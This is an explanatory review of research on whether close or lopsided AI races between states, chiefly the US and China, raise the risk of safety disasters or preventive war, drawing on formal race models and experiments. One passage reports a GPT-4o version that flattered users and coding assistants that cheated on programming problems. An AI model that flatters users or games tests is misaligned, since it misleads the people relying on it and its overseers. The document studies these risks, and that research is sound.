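# Are close or lopsided AI races more prone to crisis?

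## What do a close race, a lopsided race and a crisis mean?

An AI race is a competition in which states, often through companies on their soil, try to build more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals and to build it sooner. They compete because they believe the winner could gain a lasting advantage in wealth and military power over everyone else. Writers usually treat the finish line as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as a person and with some independence. Some look further, to superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds people at nearly all such tasks. Scholars disagree about whether a crisis is more likely when the rivals are level or when one is far ahead.

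The usual example is the race between the United States and China. According to *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, an article from the American policy research organisation RAND, both governments treat global AI leadership as a strategic imperative, and leading companies in both countries are racing toward AGI. Analysts commonly put the United States ahead, though Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

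The word "race" can refer to several contests. The essays by AI and security specialists in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) share no definition of the term, and the editors cite an article that counts five separate races between the two countries. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likens the contest to an athletics event with several disciplines. A country can lead in building the most capable systems and trail in using them in its army or factories. The arguments about crisis mostly concern the race to build such systems.

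### The gap between the rivals

The leader is the side ahead, the laggard is the side behind, and the gap is the distance between them. Analysts can measure the gap in capability (how much better the leader's systems perform) or in time (how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a game-theory paper on whether states might choose to pause, combines computing power, research progress and economic output into one number that starts at zero for perfect parity. A race is close when the gap is small enough that either side could soon be ahead. It is lopsided when it has a clear leader whom the laggard is unlikely to overtake by ordinary effort. The laggard might instead skip safety tests, steal the leader's work, or attack.

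The size of the gap, which people usually quote, is a poor description of a race on its own because it doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. If a laggard is one month behind but progresses at half the leader's speed, it will be seven months behind after a year. The race looks close, but the laggard's government, if it can see the trend, has reason to think that its position will never again be as good as it is today. If a laggard is two years behind but progresses 50% faster than the leader, it will catch up in four years. That race looks lopsided, but the leader has reason to worry about the passing of time.

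The distance to AGI can reverse which race is close and which is lopsided. If the leader of the first pair is three weeks from AGI, a month's lead is enough to win, so the race is lopsided even though it looks close. If AGI is thirty years off for the second pair, the lead could change hands several times before anybody gets there. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes this possibility in its study of races for risky technologies. In its model, knowledge grows partly by chance, so a laggard may catch up or overtake while both sides wait. The same lead in time can also represent different leads in capability. Rendall and colleagues discuss an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. If one began, a one-month lead could represent as much progress as a one-year lead did before.

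Rivals may not know how close their race is. Governments can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI in that way, and that the available tests of what it can do are imprecise and often misleading. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the actual rate of progress matters less for the risk of war than what decision-makers believe about it. A laggard that is one month behind but thinks it is two years behind will act as if it were two years behind. Bad information can also discourage war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to launch one.

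### Three kinds of crisis

Writers use "crisis", "instability" and "catastrophe" for at least three different events, and much of the disagreement about races comes from running them together.

One kind of crisis is an unintended disaster caused by cutting corners on safety. A state that wants to win builds or deploys a system before it understands the risks, and the resulting disaster harms its rival and bystanders as well as itself. Stafford and colleagues recall the physicists who met at Berkeley in the summer of 1942 to discuss the atomic bomb. Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but some worry lasted until the Trinity test in 1945, and the Americans went ahead with the test anyway. They had built the bomb partly out of fear of a German one. With AI, a weapon could malfunction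 or be stolen (criminals have already stolen and used cyberweapons that the US government made), or humans could lose control of a system more capable than they are.

The other two are deliberate attacks. In a preemptive strike, a state attacks because it thinks the other side is about to attack or to make some other irreversible move. In a preventive strike, it attacks because it expects the balance of power to worsen later. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, says the preemptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, and the preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later. Its textbook example of preemption is Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, which opened the Six-Day War, and its example of prevention is Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility. Preemption is based on signs of an imminent attack, while prevention is based on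 a forecast that may run years ahead. RAND found that preemptive attacks are quite rare. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually rejects a preventive one.

Mueller's list of possible strikes, in Kreps and colleagues, covers missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and information warfare. The targets include data centres, chip factories, power supplies, AI models and the people who build them. A laggard might strike to stop the leader from pulling away for good, and Mueller notes that a state which already had AGI might also strike to keep its advantage.

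Sources use "preemption" differently. The 2002 US National Security Strategy applied "preemptive" to attacks on threats that were not yet imminent, but RAND classes the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preventive. Roussel and colleagues use "Preemption" for a situation in which both states race ahead with AI despite the danger and nobody attacks anyone.

Because the three events have different causes, a model of one does not show how likely the others are. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early mathematical model of AI races, each team chooses only how many safety precautions to take. No team can attack another, so the model has no direct implications for war. Theories of preventive war, in turn, usually leave out accidents. The same change in the gap might make an accident less likely and an attack more likely. One event can also cause another, as when a safety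 failure starts a war. Stafford and colleagues give the example of an AI adviser that misreads intelligence data, wrongly concludes that an enemy is about to attack and recommends a preemptive strike.

### What the rivals stand to win and lose

How far a state will go depends partly on the prize, the difference it sees between winning the race and losing it. A valuable technology can offer a small prize, as AI would if it made every country rich no matter who built it first. Roussel and colleagues represent the prize as a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0, where winning confers nothing special, to 1, where the winner takes all. The prize is largest when a state expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one side dominate all others. Whether AI could deliver such a lead is in dispute. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to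 Kreps and colleagues, thinks that even a state with AGI could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear power, but a government that believed otherwise would still act on its belief.

Enmity, a related idea from the formal models, measures how bad it is for one side if the other wins, on a scale where a shared disaster is 1. Armstrong and colleagues introduced it in this form. At enmity 0, a team does not care who builds the technology. A side with enmity 0.2 that would otherwise certainly lose would accept up to a one-in-five chance of disaster in exchange for winning. At enmity 1, a rival's success is as bad as disaster. Values above 1 are conceivable and describe rivals who would rather see everyone ruined than see the other side succeed. As an example, Stafford and colleagues suggest that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety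 to catch up, whereas Russia might.

Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead in capability raises the chance of winning. Suppose one side's systems are five per cent better than the other's. If that raises its chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent, decisiveness is low, and the laggard can still win through luck or persistence. If it raises the chance to 95 per cent, decisiveness is high, and every small improvement is worth fighting for. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, treat decisiveness as a central feature of a race, separate from how far apart the rivals are.

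In the study of war, a first-move advantage is the rise in a side's chance of winning if it acts first instead of second. A state that would win 60 per cent of the time by striking first and 30 per cent of the time after being struck has a first-move advantage of 30 percentage points. Military odds are only part of the decision to strike. RAND cites Israel's choice not to preempt Egypt in October 1973, when the political damage from shooting first outweighed a considerable military benefit. Writers on AI also use the term "first-mover advantage", by which they generally mean the benefit of reaching AGI before anyone else. That benefit is part of the prize, because a state could gain enormously from inventing something first without gaining anything from attacking first.

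A commitment problem arises when a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. The leader in an AI race might sincerely offer to leave its rival alone, but the rival must still ask what would hold the leader to that offer in five years, when breaking it would do the leader little harm and the people who made it might be out of office.

### The two rival claims

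The case against close races starts from the fear of being overtaken. When rivals are level, a little extra speed may decide who wins, and the easiest way to gain speed is to skip safety work. In Armstrong and colleagues' early formal version of this argument, when teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team takes fewer precautions as the second team gets closer, and almost none when the gap is very small. Roussel and colleagues hold that states, too, are most tempted to cut corners when they are neck and neck. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, sees the same pressure already at work between AI companies. A close race may also give rivals a motive for war. If either side could win next month, each may suspect the other of preparing an irreversible move and want to strike first. On this view, a clear lead makes a race safer because the leader has time to slow down and test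 what it has built.

The argument that lopsided races are more prone to crisis is that a laggard that expects to lose for good has little reason to wait and may have a strong reason to act while it still can. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that if foreign governments think the United States is on track for a decisive strategic advantage, they may turn to preventive war or to increasingly reckless AI development to keep pace. Mueller also regards preventive attack as the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race, and thinks it might be especially likely when a competitor appears to be on track to win. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states into war either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. Rendall and colleagues observe that states that feared a rival's decisive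 advantage have resorted to preventive war before. On this view, the leader's margin itself provokes rivals, and one remedy that *Demonstrating Restraint* mentions is to deliberately preserve an international balance of AI capabilities.

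## Why would a close race make rivals push harder and take more risks?

Rivals push hardest when they are level, because a little extra effort then does the most to change who wins. If one side is already almost certain to win, more effort barely improves its chances, and the other side has little to gain from chasing it. The same reasoning applies to skipping safety tests as to adding money, staff or working hours. The rivals in these models cannot attack each other, so the danger is an unintended disaster.

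### A contest with a single round

The simplest formal model is named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Two sides compete for a prize worth V, and each side's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. If one side spends 30 and the other spends 10, the first wins three times out of four. One side, A, may also have an advantage that makes each unit it spends count as *a* units. If A spends x and the other side, B, spends y, A's chance of winning is p = ax / (ax + y).

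Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues, give the usual payoff in such contests: the value of the prize times the chance of winning it, minus the cost of the effort. For side A that is Vp − x. Side A should keep spending until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs. One more unit raises its chance of winning by p(1 − p)/x, which is worth V times as much. Setting that equal to 1 gives

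x = V × p × (1 − p).

Side B's calculation is the same with the two chances swapped, so the favourite and the underdog spend the same amount. The odds therefore depend only on the advantage *a*.

| Odds of winning | Each side spends | Prize needed to match the spending in a level contest |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 25% of the prize | the same |
| 60–40 | 24% | 1.04 times larger |
| 75–25 | 19% | 1.3 times larger |
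| 90–10 | 9% | 2.8 times larger |
| 99–1 | 1% | 25 times larger |

A 90–10 race is as intense as an even one only if its prize is about 2.8 times as large. A modest lead reduces effort only slightly. At 60–40, each side still spends 24% of the prize.

The calculation assumes that both sides value the prize equally and choose their spending once, without seeing each other's progress. A real race can last for years, and the rivals watch and respond to each other.

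### Races that unfold over time

In the 1980s, economists studied this problem through patent races, in which the first firm to make an invention gets the patent and the others get nothing. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) built two models to test the common claim that competition is intense only when the players are close and dies out once one is far enough ahead.

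His first model is a tug-of-war. The prize goes to whoever first gets a set number of steps ahead, and a player who works harder is likely to take its next step sooner. Suppose each player works at a rate of 100 when they are level. When one gets a step ahead, it still works at 100, but the laggard drops to 50. With a two-step lead, the leader works at 50 and the laggard at 12.5, and with a three-step lead, the leader works at 12.5 and the laggard at less than 2. The laggard's chance of taking the next step therefore falls from a half to a third, then a fifth, then a ninth. Both players keep making some effort until the end, but a lead soon becomes very hard to reverse.

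Few real competitions are tugs-of-war, so Vickers also modelled a race to a finish line three steps away. When both players have one step left, each works at a rate of 0.67 times the value of the prize. A leader with one step left works at only 0.38 if the rival has two steps left, and at 0.17 if the rival has three. A leader with two steps left works at 0.31 against a rival with three, so in that case having a close rival raises the leader's effort more than being close to the finish does. Vickers called this model a tentative step because it relies on one convenient formula for the cost of effort. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, later used a related model and also found that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap shrinks.

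Laggards can become so discouraged that they quit. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes a race in which any head start, however small, is enough to keep a rival out. Two firms gain experience at the same pace, and more experience means a better chance of making the discovery at any moment. The patent is valuable enough for one firm to profit from racing to the end, but not two. The firm that started earlier will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. After that it will never quit, so the other firm will have to. Both firms can foresee this, so the late starter never enters the race, even if its chance of making the discovery would have been almost as good as its rival's.

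Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found much the same pattern in a race without luck. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and otherwise the rival affects its behavior only in the first stage. Whether a lead is decisive depends on its size and on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it works. A laggard that values winning more, or works more efficiently, may still be a serious rival at a distance that would otherwise end the race.

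These results weaken once the laggard can leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues show two ways this can happen. In one, the research has two stages, and a laggard that gets lucky in the first can become the favourite. In the other, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. Firms can move one step at a time, or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost. If they are level and the finish is not too far away, both sprint. A firm one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes sprints, hoping to draw level before the leader notices, so the leader cannot relax. A firm two steps behind quits, and the leader slows to the cheaper pace. As the delay approaches zero, only firms that are exactly level keep competing.

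Both sides therefore race hard across a wider range of gaps if the laggard can leapfrog the leader, but the size of the gap still matters. Fudenberg and colleagues stress that a laggard needs some hope of becoming the favourite, not just of winning by a fluke. In AI, that hope could come from a new algorithm or from work its rivals haven't seen.

These results may not carry over to states, because the laggard quits only when two firms cannot both profit from racing to the end. If the prize were large enough for both to profit, each firm would race whatever the other did, and a head start would discourage neither. A government that thinks losing the AI race would be intolerable is in that position, so it might keep racing even after falling well behind.

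### Cutting corners to stay ahead

In a patent race, extra effort costs money, and only the firm making the effort pays. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, republished in *AI and Society* in 2016, rivals go faster by giving up safety instead of money, which raises the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

Each team in the model has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with safety 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity, which is 0.6 when enmity is 0.4.

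Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount L. If the leader chooses safety s, how safe can it afford to be? To overtake it, the laggard must cut its own safety below s − L. The laggard would then win, but it would succeed with a probability of only s − L, so that is the most it can expect from overtaking. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the laggard gets s × (1 − enmity). Overtaking is worthwhile only if

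s − L > s × (1 − enmity), which simplifies to s > L / enmity.

The leader can therefore choose any safety level up to its lead, L, divided by enmity without tempting the laggard to overtake. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and L / enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give this result for the case where every team knows every other team's capability.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The laggard would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3 to overtake, which would be worth just under 0.3 to it. Staying behind is worth 0.3, because the leader has a 0.5 chance of avoiding disaster and a safe win by the leader is worth 0.6 to the laggard. The laggard therefore has no reason to try to overtake. If enmity rises to 1 and the lead stays the same, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per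 cent. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

The leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and none once the lead is gone. How large a lead it needs to stay safe depends on the enmity between the rivals. Friendly rivals can be close and still be safe, but at enmity 1 the leader takes every precaution only if its lead is at least as large as the advantage it would gain by dropping them all.

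The formula also explains why the number of teams matters. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range and calculate the average risk. If the range is only as wide as the advantage a team gains by dropping all precautions, the chance of disaster at enmity 1 is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five, because with more teams the runner-up is more likely to be close behind. If the range is four times as wide, the risk with two teams falls to 23 per cent, because the leader is usually too far ahead for corner-cutting to close the gap.

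Emery and colleagues object to two of the assumptions, which they call extreme. The first is that the best performer always wins, however small its edge. Luck plays a part in real technology races, and they find that races in which the best performer is less certain to win are usually no more dangerous and often safer, because cutting corners is less rewarding. The second is that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's system can also do harm, because losers tend to be less capable teams that cut more corners, and because each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own. Laggards may also be more reckless than the 2013 model suggests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

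Armstrong and colleagues also assume that success is worth the same whenever it comes, so in their model the leader's only reason to hurry is the rival behind it. A leader that is far enough ahead becomes perfectly safe because it can take every precaution and still win. In reality, a leader may hurry to get the profits, weapons or cures sooner, however large its lead.

### Does a lead buy caution?

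People who want their own side to stay ahead often argue that a lead gives it time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States and its allies to keep a healthy lead over China, partly so that they could use some of it for safety during the most dangerous stretch of development. He thought a neck-and-neck race would leave no margin for that.

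By 2026, some leaders of the top AI companies were talking about slowing down together instead of racing. According to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked at the World Economic Forum that January whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September, Amodei publicly called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front.

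Miles Brundage's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues reports that in 2025 outside testers had between a few days and a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Better testing methods could explain some of the change, but Brundage argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more of the known problems before release. As examples of flaws that reached the public, he cites a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, which OpenAI had to withdraw, and reports that widely used coding assistants were cheating on programming problems.

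Brundage makes a similar case about security. RAND researchers judged that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers, yet the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. Poor security is a particular problem for a leader, because a rival that steals its work closes the gap. Brundage also notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did.

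This is good evidence that companies under competitive pressure cut corners, but weaker evidence that the size of the gap matters. Brundage doesn't compare companies with large and small leads, and the rivals he describes are mostly American firms, not states. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, disputes his view of speed. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a quick and open race might be safer than a slow one.

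In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, pushing the technology further raises profits but also raises the chance of a disaster that ends all profits for good. A firm without competitors stops when the extra profit from going further no longer outweighs the extra risk. Two competing firms go at least that far, because a rival's progress increases the proportional gain a firm gets from its own progress. With a long lead, a firm might therefore stop as early as a monopolist would, but no earlier. Even that point may be too risky for everyone else, since the firms in the model count only their own lost profits.

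*Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed pace, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. The leader can therefore spend its lead by waiting for safety to catch up, while the laggard races to draw level. Whether it does so depends on how dangerous the technology is:

- If the risk is low, both firms race.
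- If the risk is high, endless racing by both is not stable. Even against a rival that never slows down, a leader does better by holding back for a while.
- If the risk is in between, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the laggard to do after catching up.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with a leader that is slightly ahead and exactly at the limit of what is safe. If the laggard would also hold back once it drew level, the leader slows down and both firms stay safe from then on. If the laggard would keep racing, slowing down earns the leader 0.340 for each unit of its initial profits, while racing at once earns it 0.345. This difference of only about 1.5 per cent is enough to make the leader race. The leader also keeps racing if development is already far ahead of safety, because by waiting it would give up too much growth while its existing systems stayed dangerous.

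In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a close race can be safe. When the leader uses its lead to work on safety, the firms end up tied, and they stay safe because each expects the other to hold back. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a tie is the most dangerous position. Their teams choose a safety level only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. A close race is therefore more dangerous when neither side expects the other to reciprocate restraint. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

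A safe lead may not make the leader more careful. Emery and colleagues cite the writer Daniel Ellsberg, who noted that the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, kept taking unnecessary risks even after it became apparent that Germany, the rival that had justified the hurry, would lose the war. However, the Americans were still at war with Japan, which gave them another reason to finish quickly.

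## When is a rival that has fallen behind more reckless than one that is level?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the better performer always wins, so a laggard gains nothing from recklessness unless it overtakes the leader as a result. A real laggard may also be able to deploy what it already has, before it understands the risks, and hope that an inferior system is enough to win. Stafford and colleagues study this option and find that a laggard is more reckless than a level rival if losing would be almost as bad for it as a disaster and its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of winning. If either condition fails, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when the laggard catches up.

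Here too, neither side can attack the other, so the results do not show when a laggard would start a war.

### A race with three levels of knowledge

Two states are developing a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. At knowledge level 1, a state can build only a basic version, and at level 2 a more capable one. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can use it without failure or danger. In each period, the states see each other's level and simultaneously choose whether to wait or deploy. After each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level.

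Deploying means building a version of the technology and trying to gain a decisive advantage with it, for example by mass-producing autonomous drones and threatening to use them. A state at level 2 can deploy either the best version it can build or the basic version, which it understands better. An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both sides, or achieve nothing, and then the race goes on. If both states deploy, the one with the more capable version tries first. If the versions are equally capable, the order is random.

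The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets minus its enmity, and both sides get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity is always below 1, so each side would rather lose than cause a disaster.

To compare a race with a gap (one state at level 2, the other at level 1) and a level race (both at level 2), Stafford and colleagues set the risk of disaster at 11 per cent when a state deploys the best version it can build and 1 per cent when it deploys a version one level below that. They give the more capable version a 25 per cent chance of ending the race in a single attempt, whether by victory or disaster. They call the same chance for the basic version "low-tech performance", and it measures how capable the laggard is. The model's assumptions keep it between 11 and 15 per cent here. At 14 per cent, a single attempt has these odds:

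| Who deploys what | Win | Disaster | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 state, basic version | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| Level 2 state, basic version | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| Level 2 state, more capable version | 14% | 11% | 75% |

The basic version is much safer when used by a state that has reached level 2. Such a state also has little reason to use its more capable version, which raises its chance of winning by one percentage point and its chance of causing a disaster by ten. A state that catches up can therefore compete without being reckless.

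### When catching up makes the race safer

Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. Deploying the basic version gives it a 3 per cent chance of winning instead, which is worth its enmity, *e*. It also brings an 11 per cent chance of disaster, which is worse than losing by 1 − *e*. The gamble is worthwhile if

0.03 × e > 0.11 × (1 − e), which simplifies to e > 0.79.

The laggard gambles when its enmity multiplied by its low-tech performance exceeds roughly the risk of disaster. The exact threshold differs slightly because the laggard might still catch up. High enmity can make up for weak technology, and good technology for low enmity, but only up to a point. A laggard waits if it has little enmity, however good its technology, or if its technology is very poor, however strong its enmity.

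Level rivals have more to gain from waiting than one that has fallen behind. If both wait, each has an even chance of mastering the technology first, so the expected loss from waiting is only half of their enmity, *e*. They start to deploy the low-tech version when enmity multiplied by its performance exceeds twice the 1 per cent risk of disaster. If its performance is 14 per cent, that happens at an enmity of about 0.14.

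There are therefore three ranges of enmity. In the lowest, everybody waits for mastery and the race is safe. In the middle one, the laggard waits but level rivals deploy, so the risk rises when the laggard catches up. In the highest, the laggard gambles, and the risk falls when it catches up. If each state has a 1 per cent chance of moving up a level in each period, as in the paper's comparison, the model gives these chances that the race ends in disaster:

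| Enmity | What the laggard does | Risk with a gap | Risk once level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | Deploys | 41% | 6.8% |

With these values, a laggard is far more dangerous when it is desperate than when it catches up. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader already deploys the basic version while it is ahead. When the laggard catches up and does the same, the race ends sooner, but each attempt is as safe as before.

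Catching up matters more when the leader also waits while ahead. In another of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, knowledge grows much faster, and deploying the best available version carries a risk of more than about 20 per cent. Both sides wait while there is a gap and deploy the basic version once they are level, so catching up raises the chance of disaster from about 4 to about 9 per cent. The leader is willing to wait because it expects its rival to be fairly careful after catching up.

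Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. Runners who are level are unlikely to cheat if they might get caught, and a runner who is far behind gives up. The runner most tempted to cheat is in between, close enough to win but only by cheating. The risk can therefore rise and then fall as a laggard closes the gap.

This result depends on what the laggard learns as it catches up. In the model, greater knowledge makes a state both more capable and better at using the basic version safely. A laggard that stole the leader's system might gain the capability without the understanding, and so have no particular reason to become more careful.

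### Why the leader may become reckless too

A laggard that gambles could beat the leader or cause a disaster that harms it. In the model, a victory ends the race, so the leader can remove both dangers by winning first. This gives it a reason to deploy sooner, or to use its more capable version, which gets the first try. In the example with enmity at 0.9, the extra ten points of disaster risk outweigh the benefit, and the leader stays with the basic version. With other values, Stafford and colleagues find that the leader deploys the best version it has.

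The main result also holds when a disaster harms only the state responsible. The leader then no longer has a reason to win early just to prevent its rival's accident, but the laggard still gambles because it expects to lose.

Making the technology safer can also make both sides more reckless. In the example with enmity at 0.3, if safety research cuts the disaster risk of the best available version from more than 20 per cent to 16 per cent, both sides stop waiting and deploy their best versions at once. The overall chance of disaster rises from about 4 to 17 per cent. Further improvements reduce the danger, because both sides are already deploying their best versions. Stafford and colleagues call this increase in recklessness risk compensation, and suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a small safety advance until they have made a larger one.

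Unlike in a real race, research in the model moves at the same average speed whatever the states do, so a laggard cannot go faster by spending more. The paper also compares only the safest outcomes that the rivals' incentives allow, and rivals that fail to coordinate could do worse. If there are three states, with intermediate enmity and low-tech performance, the safest race can be one with two leaders and a laggard.

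The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, hosts the paper's November 2022 draft, which is labelled "preliminary", and no journal version appears to exist. The paper does not conclude that outside powers should help a laggard catch up or a leader pull away, and suggests that reducing enmity may work better. In the model, higher enmity never makes a race safer.

### What people did in an AI race experiment

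*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes an experiment in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a company competing for technological supremacy.

In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more.

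Unsafe development carried the risk of a setback, in which the winner lost everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose with how often the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A loser could not suffer a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed:

- They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. Both groups chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time.
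- They expected people's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe choices. It did not.

The 10 per cent group, added after the first results differed from the model's predictions, chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time.

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns they had not predicted. Such evidence is weaker because some patterns appear by chance. The clearest pattern they found was that people copied their rivals. In a roughly level race, a player who had just chosen safe development had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe if the rival had just chosen unsafe.

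The effect of falling behind was less clear. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing unsafe development by about a quarter, so someone who would choose it half the time when level would do so about 57 per cent of the time when one step behind. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the effect shrank and the p-value rose to 0.113 when the researchers left out the player's first choice in the game.

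The pattern also reversed among players who had just chosen unsafe development, as those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. Across all rounds combined, leaders were, if anything, slightly more likely than laggards to choose unsafe development. The title therefore claims more than the data support.

The effect of falling behind is also hard to separate from the effect of the rival's behavior, because everyone started level and a player could fall behind only if the rival had chosen unsafe development more often. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results show associations, not causes. The rules also encouraged players who were behind to take risks, since an unsafe choice could hurt them only if they came back to win or tie.

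The experiment does not test the reversal in Stafford and colleagues' model. A setback harmed only the player who caused it, and the researchers did not vary the starting gap or how much a player minded losing.

### Do level players try hardest?

Economists have run laboratory patent races mostly to test whether people invest most when they are level. *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers' 1987 model and found little support for it. Level players invested more as they approached the finish, but this may have been part of a general tendency to invest more as the race went on. Investment mostly did not change with the gap in the way the model predicted. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and a widening gap did not leave the leader racing almost alone.

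Later experiments are more favourable to the theory. In *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied contests with several prizes and no fixed end. In most versions, one player settled into a lasting lead. A 2008 draft of the paper reports that investment was highest when the rivals were close. According to the draft, concerns about rivalry had little to do with this, and a model of players who usually choose the more profitable option but sometimes make mistakes explained it well enough.

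*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) offers the clearest support. Its race resembled the one by Fudenberg and colleagues, in which level firms sprint and a firm two steps behind quits. The difference was that when both players made an effort, each also learned from the other. On average, level players tried hardest, followed by leaders and then followers. Players who started behind won least often.

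Level players may also be more willing to cooperate. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could choose to do their research together. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they tended to stop as they approached the finish.

None of these experiments let players skip safety precautions, so they measure effort, not recklessness. A laggard could invest less than a level rival and still be more likely to cause an accident. Extra research costs a laggard money even if it still loses, which is a reason to spend less, but a gamble looks more attractive when the laggard will probably lose anyway. People often take greater risks when they have a low chance of winning, according to Fernández Domingos and Han's review of contest experiments.

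### From paid players to governments

Small-stakes experiments can show whether people respond to the incentives in a race as a model assumes. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants copied unsafe behavior even though they were strangers playing for a few pounds, so such copying does not require a long history of hostility. Kassab and Xie's experiment shows that followers may try less hard even when nobody tells them the race is lost.

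Such experiments cannot show how large these effects would be among states. An online player decides alone in less than two minutes, while a government has advisers, intelligence agencies and domestic opponents, and may take years. Higher stakes could make its leaders more careful or more desperate not to lose.

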